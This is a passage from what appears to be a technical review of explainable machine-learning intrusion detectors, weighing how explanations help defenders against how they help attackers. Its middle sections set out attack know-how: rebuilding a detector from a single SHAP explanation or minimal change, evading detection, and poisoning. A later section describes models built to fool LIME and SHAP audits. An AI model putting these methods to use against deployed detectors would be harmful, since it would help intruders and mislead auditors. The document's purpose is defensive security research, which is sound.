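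*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) points out that CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier, so it can miss patterns the classifier depends on. It could also flag a record for an unusual value in a feature that the classifier ignores. When a misclassified record is far from the training data, unfamiliarity may therefore have caused the error, but the distance doesn't prove it. A stronger test is to add similar traffic to the training data and see whether the errors disappear.

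Unfamiliar traffic and an accident of the dataset can also combine to cause an error. Heartbleed attacks make a server leak the contents of its memory. In the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the attack's connections stay open between messages, although the attack does not require this. A random forest trained on the dataset recognised none of 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks in which the connection closed after the server's reply.

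The repair is to add attacks that vary in the relevant way to the training data. Flood and colleagues generated floods for 60 combinations of web page size and bandwidth, whereas the Hulk floods in CIC-IDS2017 all targeted the same page under the same network conditions. In the most uniform cluster of floods, the share of nearly identical pairs fell from 98% to 62%. These figures measure the data's variety, not the accuracy of a detector trained on it.

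### An invented group of false alarms

In this invented case, a company replaces its backup server, and the detector then classifies 120 backup connections as floods. The minimal changes for 114 of those connections include the initial window size. The engineer runs the following checks.

| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Look for attack records with identical features | None for 117 of the 120 alarms |
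| Inspect the packets of the 50 nearest attack records | 49 are real floods |
| Give the false alarms the old server's window size | 108 become benign |
| Give 500 correctly classified benign connections the new server's window size | 395 become false alarms |
| Measure the distance to benign training records, ignoring window size | Normal for 115 of the 120 alarms |

Overlap and wrong labels can explain only a few of these errors. Apart from their window size, the backups also resemble familiar traffic. The two interventions show that the detector relies heavily on this feature, but the attack tool would work with any window size. The new server has the same window size as the machine that generated the floods in the training data.

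The engineer removes the feature, retrains the detector and tests both versions on 200 new backup connections. The old version raises 171 false alarms and the new one 9. The new version catches 93.6% of held-out attacks, down from 94.0%. Even a drop to 70% would not have justified restoring the feature, because the old score would then have depended on a setting that any attacker can change. The engineer then computes minimal changes for the nine remaining false alarms to check whether the detector now relies on another feature that identifies the server's operating system.

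### Retraining on modified records

Marino and colleagues left it to future research to improve accuracy with their explanations, without adding new data. One could add each modified record to the training set with its true class, but the detector already classifies that record correctly, so training on it would change the detector little.

For example, training the three-feature linear detector on the script's original record, labelled benign, for one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy with a step size of 1 lowers the script's score from 2.00 to 0.12. The same step on the modified record lowers the script's score only to 1.35. The modified record lies at the boundary, where the loss has a smaller gradient, and it has a lower count, so the step corrects the weight for count less.

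For missed attacks, this kind of retraining could cause false alarms. The modified version of a slow attack may describe harmless traffic, and adding it to the training data with the label "attack" would teach the detector to flag such traffic.

Explanations have measurably improved detectors in other ways. Han and colleagues used DeepAID's explanations to find the faulty feature code behind most of Kitsune's false alarms. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used attributions to remove features, which made models smaller but slightly less accurate. Engelen and colleagues measured an improvement from inspecting packets and correcting the data. None of these experiments measured what minimal changes contribute to a repair. One could test this by giving one group of engineers the minimal changes and another a list of features with unusual values, then comparing how many errors each group corrects in the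 same time.

### Explanations for analysts

Analysts handle alerts one at a time and usually cannot retrain the detector. Neupane and colleagues argue that analysts need detailed explanations of misclassifications to decide how to prevent future attacks, but they assume this rather than test it. According to El-Mahmoud and colleagues, studies of practitioners show that explanations must help people verify alerts, investigate them and reason about what to do next.

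A minimal change could help an analyst verify an alert. If the change lowers the connection count, the analyst can find out which program made the 60 connections. But a real flood also has a minimal change, so the change does not show whether the alert is false.

Explanations can also point to the wrong features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered records and checked whether LIME's explanations identified the altered features. The top-ranked feature was an altered one in 6.4% of cases with standard LIME and in 15.2% with the protocol-aware version. They treat whether explanations help analysts as a separate question. To test this for minimal changes, an experiment could show analysts the same alerts with and without the minimal change, and record how long each verdict takes and how often it is right. The alerts should include real attacks, because an analyst who sees that a small change would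 have made the detector label a connection "benign" might dismiss a real attack.

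## What the explanations give an attacker

The search that corrects an intrusion detector's error can also produce one. Marino and colleagues note that their optimisation problem serves different purposes depending on the record and the target class, and they suggest using it to deceive the classifier to assess its vulnerabilities. An attacker could do the same, or learn from explanations that the defenders have computed. Khan and colleagues count attacks that exploit explanations among the major issues facing explainable detectors.

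Explanations could help an attacker a lot if they have nothing else, but would help little if they already have a copy of the model, because they could compute the explanations themselves. Most published experiments concern attackers who have the model or its scores, so they provide little evidence about the case where leaked explanations would matter most.

### The same search with another target

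Marino and colleagues derive their method from a general statement of an attack on a classifier:

$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}) - \Omega(\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x} \in A(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the effect on the model, $\Omega$ measures how easily the defender could detect the alteration, and $A(x)$ is the set of valid inputs the adversary can reach. Their method uses the cross-entropy for the target class as $\mathcal{L}$, the squared distance as $\Omega$, and the feature bounds to define the valid inputs. A short distance makes an attack harder to notice, and in an explanation it keeps the modified record close to the connection the analyst is asking about.

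Switching the target class changes what the result is good for.

| Original record | Model's output | Target class | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | DoS | Benign | Explain a false alarm |
| DoS | Benign | DoS | Explain a missed attack |
| DoS | DoS | Benign | Evade the detector |
| Benign | Benign | DoS | Cause a false alarm |

The last use might appeal to someone who wants to bury a real attack under hundreds of false alerts.

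The search does not use the record's true class as input, so if nobody has investigated an alert, the change the search finds might explain a false alarm or show how to evade the detector.

### Why missed attacks reveal the most

A missed attack is real traffic that passed the detector, so attackers can produce such traffic. But they cannot tell from the traffic alone why it passed, because it may differ from a detected attack in dozens of features, most of them irrelevant. An explanation narrows these down to the values that the detector associated with harmless traffic. If several missed attacks share such values, an attacker has some reason to expect that attacks with those values will be missed again.

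For a linear detector with two classes, explanations of false alarms reveal as much as explanations of missed attacks. The minimal changes point in opposite directions but lead to the same boundary. A neural network's boundary can bend, so a false alarm may lie near a part of it that no real attack approaches. The explanation of a missed attack describes the boundary near at least one real attack, which is the part an attacker cares about.

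Attackers can also collect such errors more easily than defenders, who often do not know which attacks they missed. Attackers know which of their own connections were hostile, so if they can also see which ones raised alerts, they can list the missed attacks.

### Features, directions and distances

Even a bare ranking of important features saves an attacker work. There are 10,660 ways to choose three of NSL-KDD's 41 features, and a ranking narrows these to one. If the ranking does not show whether to raise or lower each value, the attacker still has eight combinations to try, though someone who knows network traffic could guess some of the directions.

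A minimal change shows which direction to move each feature and how far the record must move in total to reach the decision boundary. For the three-feature linear detector used earlier, a record with a score of 2.0 is a straight-line distance of 0.82 from the boundary, and a record with a score of 0.5 is 0.20 from it. An attacker who learned these distances for two versions of an attack could tell which was closer to evading detection, even without seeing the changes.

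Feature attributions do not state this distance, but they can reveal as much or more. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value equals the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. The script's standardised values are 1.0, −0.2 and −0.3, so its SHAP values are 2.0, 0.2 and 0.3. Dividing the second list by the first gives the weights 2, −1 and −1. SHAP explanations usually also include the model's average output, here −0.5, which is the constant in the detector's formula. One explanation has therefore exposed the entire detector. (The division fails for a feature that is exactly at its mean, and for a neural network the result would only be a rough local guide.)

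Average changes reveal less about individual connections, but an attacker may be able to obtain them more easily. A vendor that keeps the explanations of customers' alerts private might still publish a chart of average changes in a product report. For a linear detector, that chart can closely resemble one of the model's weights.

### Rebuilding the detector

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its outputs. An attacker can test altered traffic on the copy instead of sending it to the real detector, where each failed attempt may raise an alert.

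For a linear detector with two classes, one exact minimal change can be enough. If $Q$ is the identity and no bound limits the change, $r$ is a multiple of the weight vector $w$, and the modified record $\hat{x}$ lies on the boundary. The boundary is therefore

$$r^T(x - \hat{x}) = 0.$$

The script's change is (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), and its modified record is (0.33, 0.13, 0.03). Substituting these and rescaling gives $2 \cdot \text{count} - \text{duration} - \text{login} = 0.5$, which is the detector's actual boundary. The explanation doesn't show how quickly the score rises away from the boundary, but an attacker doesn't need that to predict the class.

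An attacker can recover the direction almost as well from an inexact search. For this detector, every gradient of the cross-entropy is a multiple of $w$, so the record moves along one line even if the search stops early or overshoots, and only the estimate of the boundary's position is slightly wrong. Rounding hides more of the direction. When the search had to keep the script's login flag at 0, the change was (−0.8, 0.4, 0), which does not reveal that the detector uses the flag.

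How much an explanation reveals also depends on the distance measure. Under the L1 distance, the script's minimal change lowers only the count, by 1. This gives an attacker one point on the boundary and shows that no feature has a larger weight than count. Two more explanations of suitably different records would give the three points needed to determine the boundary. For a linear detector with 41 numerical features, an attacker would need 41 such explanations instead of one.

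For a neural network, one explanation describes only a small part of the decision boundary. Where the boundary is smooth and no bound restricts the change, the shortest straight-line change meets the boundary at a right angle, so the explanation gives a point on it and the local slope. With many explanations, an attacker could train a substitute network on the original records and their modified versions. The two records in each pair lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so a pair is more informative than two random records that the detector would classify confidently.

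Agreement on the flows that the original detector flags is a better guide to what the attacker has gained than overall agreement, the usual measure of a copy's quality. In the invented traffic mix from the beginning, the detector outputs "benign" for 93,924 of 100,000 flows, so a useless copy that always outputs "benign" would agree with it 93.9% of the time.

In *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity* (2021), Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac used counterfactual explanations to build extraction, evasion, membership inference and poisoning attacks. Their research group, ASEADOS, describes the study as one of the first on the adversarial side of explainable AI in cybersecurity.

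An attacker using membership inference tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which for an intrusion detector may include an organisation's private traffic. Some counterfactual methods, such as FACE, return real records from a dataset. If that dataset is the training data, each explanation contains a training record. Methods that compute new records expose the data less directly, but a record's distance from the decision boundary can still be a clue if the model is more confident about its training records.

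Poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the next version of the model makes errors the attacker wants. Explanations could help the attacker because they show where the model's decision boundary lies, and mislabelled records near that boundary can shift it. The attacker also needs a way to change the training data, which an organisation may provide if it retrains automatically on recent traffic.

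### When the attacker can see scores

SHAP and LIME can explain a model using only its outputs, so an attacker who can query a detector may not need the defender's explanations. *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (Okada, Jmila and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who could submit records and see the detector's scores but knew nothing of its internals.

The researchers trained one neural network on CIC-IDS2017 and another on TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, then adapted both to traffic from their own laboratory network. They used explanations of missed attacks to choose a feature, altered that feature in real attack traffic and confirmed that the attacks still worked. The attacks were password guessing and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker injects code into a web page.

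The evasion rate was 95.65% for password guessing against the CIC-IDS2017 detector and 100% in the other three combinations. An earlier version of the method, which used Integrated Gradients and full access to the model, had reached the same rates against the CIC-IDS2017 detector. Losing access to the model's internals therefore did not measurably reduce evasion in these tests. However, the rates were so close to 100% that the experiment could not have shown much benefit from better access.

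The explanations' contribution is harder to determine because Okada and colleagues did not compare their method with any rival, or with arbitrary alterations of the same attacks. The detectors had adapted to a narrow range of traffic from a small network, so they may have failed on many kinds of altered attack. If arbitrarily altered attacks had evaded them 90% of the time, the explanations would have added at most ten percentage points.

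The method also depended on people's judgement, because an explanation ranks features by their influence on the model, whether or not an attacker can control them. In one of the four cases, three of the five highest-ranked features were unsuitable because the attacker could not change them or the researchers had ruled them out, so the researchers chose features further down the list. Okada and colleagues name this manual work as a limitation, along with the need for scores, which real attackers often cannot see.

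*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) provides the comparison missing here, though for malware and images instead of network traffic. The attacker did not know the model but knew which features it used. Amich and Eshete first altered samples without guidance, then repeated the attack using LIME or SHAP to select features that supported the correct class. The table shows the models' accuracy.

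| Data | Model | Original samples | Altered without guidance | Altered with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program behaviour | Neural network | 96% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Program behaviour | Logistic regression | 95% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Program behaviour | Random forest | 96% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Program behaviour | Decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Program behaviour | Extra trees | 96% | 16.3% | 0% |
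| Program file contents | Boosted trees | 97.3% | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| Program file contents | Neural network | 93% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

Unguided alterations lowered accuracy by 75 points on average, so most of the models were easy to attack even without explanations. Using explanations to guide the alterations lowered accuracy by a further 13 points on average, ranging from 0.4 for one neural network to 28.9 for the boosted trees, which had resisted the unguided attack best. The guided results alone would have made the explanations look far more important than they were.

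Amich and Eshete also found that an average of 36% of the changes in a sample supported the correct class, and so worked against the attacker, when explanations didn't guide the changes, compared with 16% when they did. This suggests that explanations reduce wasted changes, but the measurement is partly circular because the study used LIME and SHAP both to select the features and to assess whether changing them had helped. For the random forest, 51% of the guided changes still counted as working against the attacker, yet every altered sample evaded the model.

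These experiments altered only the numbers that the models received. Amich and Eshete say that the effect on real programs is outside their scope, so the results do not show how many altered malware files would still run.

### When the attacker has the model

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) compares guided and random alterations of network traffic records. The detector was a neural network trained on InSDN, a dataset of traffic from software-defined networks. It used six values from each of a connection's first ten packets and separated benign from malicious traffic with an F1 score of 99.96%.

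The researchers used their own copy of the model and a version of SHAP designed for neural networks to explain 100 correctly detected attack records. They used the explanations to choose which feature to change, then searched for the smallest change to that feature alone that would make the detector output "benign". This is the reversed form of the search for a minimal change.

Altering the top-ranked feature succeeded for 94 of 100 other attack records. Altering the next two features did not help with the remaining six. These records had played no part in the explanations, so what an attacker learns from some connections can apply to others.

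For comparison, the researchers tried up to three randomly chosen features per record, again one at a time, and succeeded in 54% of cases. But they ran this test on a different set, the first 100 records, which were the ones they had explained. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 40-point gap between two samples of this size, so the explanations probably did help. The exact benefit is uncertain because the two sets may have contained different mixtures of attacks.

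The random result also gives an estimate of how quickly an attacker could succeed without explanations. If each random feature has the same independent chance of success, a rate of 54% after three attempts implies a chance of about 23% per attempt. Eleven attempts would then give a success rate of about 94%, though each attempt can involve many queries because the search tries successive values of the feature. In practice, some features worked far better than others, and an attacker would soon notice which ones. Mangiacapre and colleagues report that the success rates of the random alterations closely resembled the SHAP ranking, so the random trials provided much of the same information as the explanations.

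The most influential feature had a typical value in benign traffic that never occurred in the attack records. Giving the attacks this value was not enough to evade detection, and they needed one well beyond it. A high evasion rate therefore does not mean that the records lay close to the decision boundary, and a simpler check might detect such extreme values. The researchers kept the values within permitted ranges, but they altered records, not live traffic, and did not test whether the attacks would still have worked.

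The experiment compares SHAP with random guessing but not with gradient-based search, which is the most important comparison for an attacker who has the model. Such an attacker can compute gradients and search for a change to all 60 values together without using explanations, so random guessing is a weak baseline. SHAP might still help this attacker find a change to one feature, which could be easier to carry out than a slight change to many.

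### When the attacker has only the explanations

The value of an explanation to an attacker is easiest to calculate for a linear detector with two classes and 41 numerical features. The table gives the number of queries an attacker would need to find the detector's decision boundary without explanations.

| What the attacker can see | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | 0 |
| Its scores | 42 |
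| Only the predicted class | about 410 |
| Nothing | impossible |

The 42 queries correspond to the 41 weights and the constant. Someone who sees only the class can find a point on the boundary by taking two records of different classes and repeatedly halving the gap between them. Ten halvings locate the point to within a thousandth of the original gap, and determining the boundary takes 41 such points. One exact minimal change, measured in straight-line distance, replaces all of these queries because it gives an attacker with no other access the entire boundary. It adds nothing for an attacker who already has the weights.

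A neural network would require many more queries in every case except the first, and one explanation would replace only some of them, but the order should stay the same. Okada and colleagues gave their attacker the scores, and Mangiacapre and colleagues gave their attacker the model, so neither study measured how much explanations help an attacker with less access.

Lending is the usual setting for counterfactual explanations, and a refused applicant who receives one can change the next application. In intrusion detection, the sender of a suspicious connection receives no explanation and may not even learn that there was an alert, because many detectors only notify analysts. To obtain explanations, an attacker would need something like a stolen analyst account, a leaked incident report or the help of an insider. A stolen analyst account would probably also allow more harmful actions than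 reading explanations.

A more ordinary route is to buy the same product and study it in a laboratory. Explanations of the purchased copy apply to every customer's detector if the vendor supplies the same model to all of them. If each customer retrains the model on local traffic, the explanations apply only where the detectors have learned the same patterns. Neither Okada and colleagues nor Mangiacapre and colleagues tested whether explanations of one detector help an attacker against another.

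## Protecting a detector that explains itself

Defenders can restrict access to a detector's explanations, make the detector harder to evade, or use explanations to look for altered traffic. Some of these measures reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic. Most of the tests altered the model's numeric inputs rather than real packets.

### Who sees the explanations

An analyst investigating the monitoring script's false alarm needs to know that a high count and a short duration triggered it, but readers of a public incident report do not. Neupane and colleagues recommend tailoring explanations to different groups, and an organisation could do this for security as well as clarity. Engineers might see complete modified records, analysts the explanations of their own alerts, and customers only the names of a few features. Explanations of missed attacks need the tightest control because they help attackers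 most.

Restricting access to explanations does not change the model or its accuracy. However, analysts lose time if they have to request explanations, and organisations that keep them secret cannot warn one another about a shared weakness.

Showing less precise explanations offers limited protection. Suppose the software rounds every change to the nearest half standard deviation. For the three-feature linear detector, the script's change of (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which hides that count has twice the weight of the other features. But a record with a score of 12 has a minimal change of (−4, 2, 2), which rounding does not alter, so an attacker who sees it learns the relative weights exactly. Showing only directions, such as "lower count, longer duration", hides the relative weights, but an attacker can still move further in those directions until the alerts stop.

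Defenders can also hide the model's scores and limit the number of queries. A limit works only where queries pass through an interface the defender controls, so it does not protect a copy an attacker has bought.

Keeping explanations secret cannot make a fragile model robust. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost without using explanations. Square Attack uses the model's scores and up to 150 queries per record to try random changes, keeping those that increase the error. HopSkipJump, the search described earlier, uses only the predicted class. The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered records and its accuracy under attack, averaged over limits of 0 to 0.3 standard deviations on the change to any feature.

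| Dataset | Model | Unaltered | Attacker sees scores | Attacker sees only the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

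Hiding the scores seems to help a lot on UNSW-NB15 but hardly at all on NF-ToN-IoT, which has only ten features. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of hiding them, because HopSkipJump ran for only eight rounds per record and might have done better with more. It also ran on 120 records instead of 300.

These figures are not evasion rates, because they include false alarms on altered benign records and because the altered records did not have to represent valid traffic. Still, the models' accuracy collapsed after changes of less than a third of a standard deviation, and the attacks used no leaked explanations.

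### Training on altered attacks

Adversarial training is meant to make the detector less fragile. An engineer alters attack records until the detector misses them, adds them to the training data with the label "attack", and retrains the detector. The altered records should obey the rules for valid traffic and still describe a working attack. Otherwise the detector learns to resist changes that nobody can make, or to flag harmless connections.

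Suppose an attacker slows a flood, giving its record a count of 30, a duration of 6.3 seconds and no login. In standardised units this is (0.2, 0.5, −0.3). The linear detector gives the record a score of −0.3 and misses it. One step of gradient descent on this record, with a step size of 1, raises the score to 0.49, so the detector catches the flood. But the same step raises the score of an exactly average record from −0.50 to 0.07, which causes a false alarm if that record is benign. Normal training also includes benign records, which would push the boundary back, but catching slow floods still conflicts with avoiding false alarms wherever those floods resemble ordinary traffic.

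Retraining also changes the explanations, so an explanation saved beforehand no longer describes the detector. The length of the script's minimal change grows from 0.82 to 1.06. The change in count rises from 0.67 to 0.89, while the change in duration falls from 0.33 to 0.30.

Rajhans and Khawarev measured the effect of adding FGSM examples, with changes of up to 0.05 standard deviations, on a neural network. They report that average accuracy under attack rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.12, and that accuracy on unaltered records fell by 2–4%. In the invented traffic mix described earlier, a fall of three percentage points would mean 3,000 more errors per 100,000 flows. If all of them were false alarms, analysts would have about four times as many to investigate.

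The reported gain looks too large for UNSW-NB15. The network's average accuracy under FGSM was 0.692 before retraining, so a gain of 0.08 would bring it to 0.772. Retraining should have lowered its accuracy on unaltered records from 0.774 to about 0.75. An attack should not make a model more accurate, so either the gain was smaller on this dataset or the network had learned to recognise traces of FGSM.

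For the tree models, the researchers expanded the training data by a quarter with records altered by Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's average accuracy under this attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340, while its accuracy on unaltered records fell by only 0.007. At the largest alteration, however, it classified only 7% of records correctly. XGBoost's accuracy rose by 0.075 against Square Attack and 0.081 against HopSkipJump, so its improvement was not specific to the attack used in training. The random forest did not improve against HopSkipJump. On a dataset of phishing addresses, a random forest became slightly worse after the same training, which the researchers attribute to alterations that were too strong.

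All these alterations were made without applying the rules for valid traffic, and Rajhans and Khawarev leave for future work a version that follows those rules. The gain against attacks that someone could actually send is therefore unknown.

A poorly chosen test can also make a detector look as if it needs no protection. ZOO, another attack that uses the model's scores, estimates gradients by making tiny changes to one feature at a time, which reveals almost nothing about a tree model such as XGBoost. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's average accuracy was 0.997 under ZOO and 0.438 under Square Attack.

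### Changing what the detector reads

Removing a feature that attackers control stops them from using it to evade detection. If the linear detector ignores duration, its score for the slowed flood rises from −0.3 to 0.2, and it catches the attack. But a harmless transfer with a count of 45, a duration of 12.6 seconds and no login goes from −0.2 to 1.0 and becomes a false alarm. The minimal change for this error can include only count and login, so the analyst would not learn that the long duration had previously led the detector to classify such connections as harmless.

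The loss of accuracy depends on which features are removed. El-Mahmoud and colleagues removed about 90% of their features with little loss of accuracy, but they removed the ones that mattered least to the model. An attacker may control some of the features that matter most.

A milder measure, feature squeezing, keeps the features but reduces their precision. *Adversarial attack and defense in AI-powered intrusion detection* proposes APELID+, a detector that combines feature squeezing with adversarial training. If a detector rounds counts to the nearest 20, lowering a count from 60 to 55 has no effect, while lowering it to 45 does. Rounding also makes benign and hostile records identical if they differ only slightly, which can reduce accuracy. A search for minimal changes has to step from one rounding threshold to the next, so a gradient search has the same difficulty as with flags.

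Defenders can also add a second detector with different inputs, such as server logs in addition to flow records. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 1% of benign connections and their errors are independent. If an alert from either one is enough, the 946 false alarms in the invented mix become about 1,880. If both must flag a connection, about nine remain, but an attacker then needs to evade just one detector.

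Two models that read the same flow record offer less protection than two with separate inputs, because alterations that deceive one model often deceive another. The random forest and XGBoost both did badly against Square Attack on UNSW-NB15, but Rajhans and Khawarev attacked them separately and did not test whether one alteration would deceive both. When the inputs are separate, a leaked explanation of one detector reveals little directly about the other, but the analyst needs an explanation from each detector that raised the alert.

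### Explanations as an alarm

If a detector classifies an altered attack as benign for unusual reasons, its explanation may reveal the alteration. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Using Explainable AI* (2021) proposed an early version of this idea. The method first trains a support vector machine, which separates classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest training records, and collects LIME explanations of normal records. During detection, it uses those explanations to check the detector's outputs.

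For example, a detector might usually accept normal connections because of their service and byte counts. The method would then flag a new connection accepted almost entirely because of its duration. Khan and colleagues judge that such methods still miss various adversarial attacks, and that attackers can manipulate the explanations.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) replaced LIME with SHAP. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the SHAP scores of unaltered records and set a threshold at the 99th percentile of its errors on separate unaltered records. A new record triggers an alarm if the error in reconstructing its SHAP scores exceeds that threshold.

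*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) studies two recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, which read short sequences of flows. Its alarm measures how far the SHAP scores move after an alteration and how many features remain among the most important. The table gives the results of the larger test, which used 2,000 samples.

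| | Sharma and colleagues | Maseno and colleagues, LSTM | Maseno and colleagues, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIC-IoT2023 | TON_IoT | TON_IoT |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM |
| Detection rate | 99.5%, 100%, 99.0% | 72% | 71% |
| False alarm rate | 0.45% | 15% | 14% |
| Did the attacker try to evade the alarm? | No | No | No |

The results for the recurrent networks need a different interpretation from the usual one. Maseno and colleagues compared the explanation of each altered record with that of its unaltered original, which a defender who receives an altered attack does not have. In the smaller of their two tests, they counted a record as positive if the alteration had changed the model's output. They probably used the same definition in the larger test, because its figures imply that 37% and 47% of the records were positive, which matches the rates at which FGSM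 changed the two models' outputs.

The 14% and 15% are therefore probably alarms on altered records that had failed to change the model's output, not false alarms on ordinary traffic. Anyone who had both versions of a record could identify every positive case without SHAP by comparing the model's two outputs. The experiment shows that successful alterations tend to shift explanations more than unsuccessful ones, but it does not test an alarm that a defender could use on live traffic.

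The alarm that Sharma and colleagues built doesn't need the original, unaltered record for comparison, so a defender could run it. Its false alarm rate of 0.45% is harder to interpret. Their formula for the SHAP scores used in training selects only malicious records, so the 10,000 unaltered test records may not have included benign traffic. If the rate did hold for benign traffic, the alarm would go off for about 426 of the 94,600 benign flows in the hypothetical mix. If that traffic also contained ten altered attacks, at most about one alarm in 44 would be genuine.

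They also compared their alarm with what they call an adversarially trained model, which raised false alarms on 2.65% of unaltered records and missed between 8% and 34% of altered ones. Because this model was another autoencoder rather than a retrained intrusion detector, the comparison does not show whether explanations protect a network better than ordinary adversarial training does.

The results also call for caution because the average SHAP scores for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features. The two attacks alter records differently, and the alarm missed 52 records from one and 96 from the other, so at least one set of scores is probably wrong.

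The high detection rates may also come from impossible records, because the attacks could change protocol columns in ways that no real connection could. Under PGD, the feature for Telnet, an old remote-access protocol, rose from 37th to 10th in importance. Checking records against the protocol rules might catch many of the same ones with less computation.

A similar system in *An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples* (2023) recognised adversarial inputs with 99.46% accuracy, but it did this with a separate neural network and used SHAP only to explain that network's outputs.

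An alarm that relies on explanations also has to generate one for every flow the detector classifies as benign, because successful evasion produces no alert. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds per explanation for standard LIME on a neural network. At that rate, explaining 100,000 flows would take two and a half hours on one machine.

The attackers in these experiments knew the detector's internals but did not try to evade the alarm. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for an alteration that evades the detector while keeping the explanation close to normal. This added condition should make evasion harder, but measuring how much harder would require testing such an attacker. Maseno and colleagues list the lack of such a test among the limits of their work.

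### Models that mislead the explainer

So far the defender has trusted the detector and its explanations, but a dishonest supplier or an insider could build a detector that behaves badly and still produces explanations that look harmless.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a model can hide its bias from these two explanation methods. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered records, which often look different from real data. The researchers therefore combined a biased model, which handled real records, with a harmless one, which handled records that looked like an explainer's queries. They tested the combination on criminal justice, crime and credit data, with a biased model that used only one sensitive feature, such as race.

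When the harmless model used a single unrelated feature, LIME ranked that feature first for 100%, 100% and 91% of the records in the three datasets. The deception also removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's explanations for 84% to 100% of records. The combined model agreed with the biased one on all real records when it was built to fool LIME, but on only 75% to 91% of them when it was built to fool SHAP.

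In *Deceiving Post-hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection*, Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues apply the idea to a detector that secretly disadvantages a competitor's service. They propose that an auditor submit real and altered records separately and measure how much the two sets of outputs differ. An honest detector can also respond differently to unusual records, so the auditor needs a threshold. The researchers leave how to choose it to future work.

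An explainer that queries only rule-valid records, as in the theorem by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, would block part of this deception. A model built to deceive could still treat valid but unusual records differently from ordinary ones.

Minimal changes can also be manipulated in another way. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks so that a search from the original record would stop at a distant local minimum, while the same search from a slightly shifted record would find a much closer solution. They trained the networks to hide unequal treatment of two groups of people, and tested four search methods.

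The largest effect was on the search method of Wachter and colleagues, using the crime data. For one group, the search found changes with an average size of 35.3. When it started from the shifted records, it found changes only 1.76 from the originals, about 20 times smaller. The manipulated network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the manipulation. In the other seven combinations of dataset and search method, the changes shrank by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5.

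A detector built this way could make attack records appear far from the decision boundary. An analyst would see that the smallest changes found were large and conclude that evasion was difficult, even though the builder knew of a small change that worked. The researchers did not test network traffic, but the weakness comes from gradient search, which Marino and colleagues also use.

Slack and colleagues tried three remedies on the crime data. Adding random noise to the starting record worked best and cut the hidden shift's advantage to 1.2 times. This remedy does not alter the detector, though repeated searches may give different explanations. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, but for an intrusion detector this limit could exclude the feature that caused the error. A network with a quarter of the parameters reduced the manipulation but lowered accuracy from about 80% to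 72%.

An analyst can guard against this manipulation by running several searches from noisy starting points and keeping the shortest result. A second explanation method may also help if the supplier did not prepare for it. In the 2019 experiments, models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. However, the supplier may learn which method is used, because auditors often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does.

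Attackers can also influence an explanation through their traffic, even if the detector is honest. Rajhans and Khawarev found that ZOO's alterations shifted XGBoost's SHAP scores although they barely affected its accuracy. To measure this, they averaged the shift over all features and defined a stability index,

$$1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{D(\epsilon)}{D(\epsilon_{\max})}\, d\epsilon,$$

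where $D(\epsilon)$ is the average shift when each feature can change by up to $\epsilon$. If the shift grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, the index is 0.5. On HIKARI-2021, it was 0.056 for XGBoost and 0.140 for the random forest, so small alterations shifted the explanations almost as much as large ones. The index does not show how large the shifts were, because it divides them by their own final value.

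If analysts tend to dismiss alerts that a small change would clear, an attacker could exploit that habit. Suppose the linear detector gives a flood a score of 5, and the attacker lowers it to 0.5 by opening fewer connections at once. The detector still catches the flood, but the minimal change needed to clear the alert shrinks from 2.04 to 0.20, so the flood looks like a borderline false alarm. Before closing such an alert, the analyst should check the server's load or other evidence that does not come from the detector.
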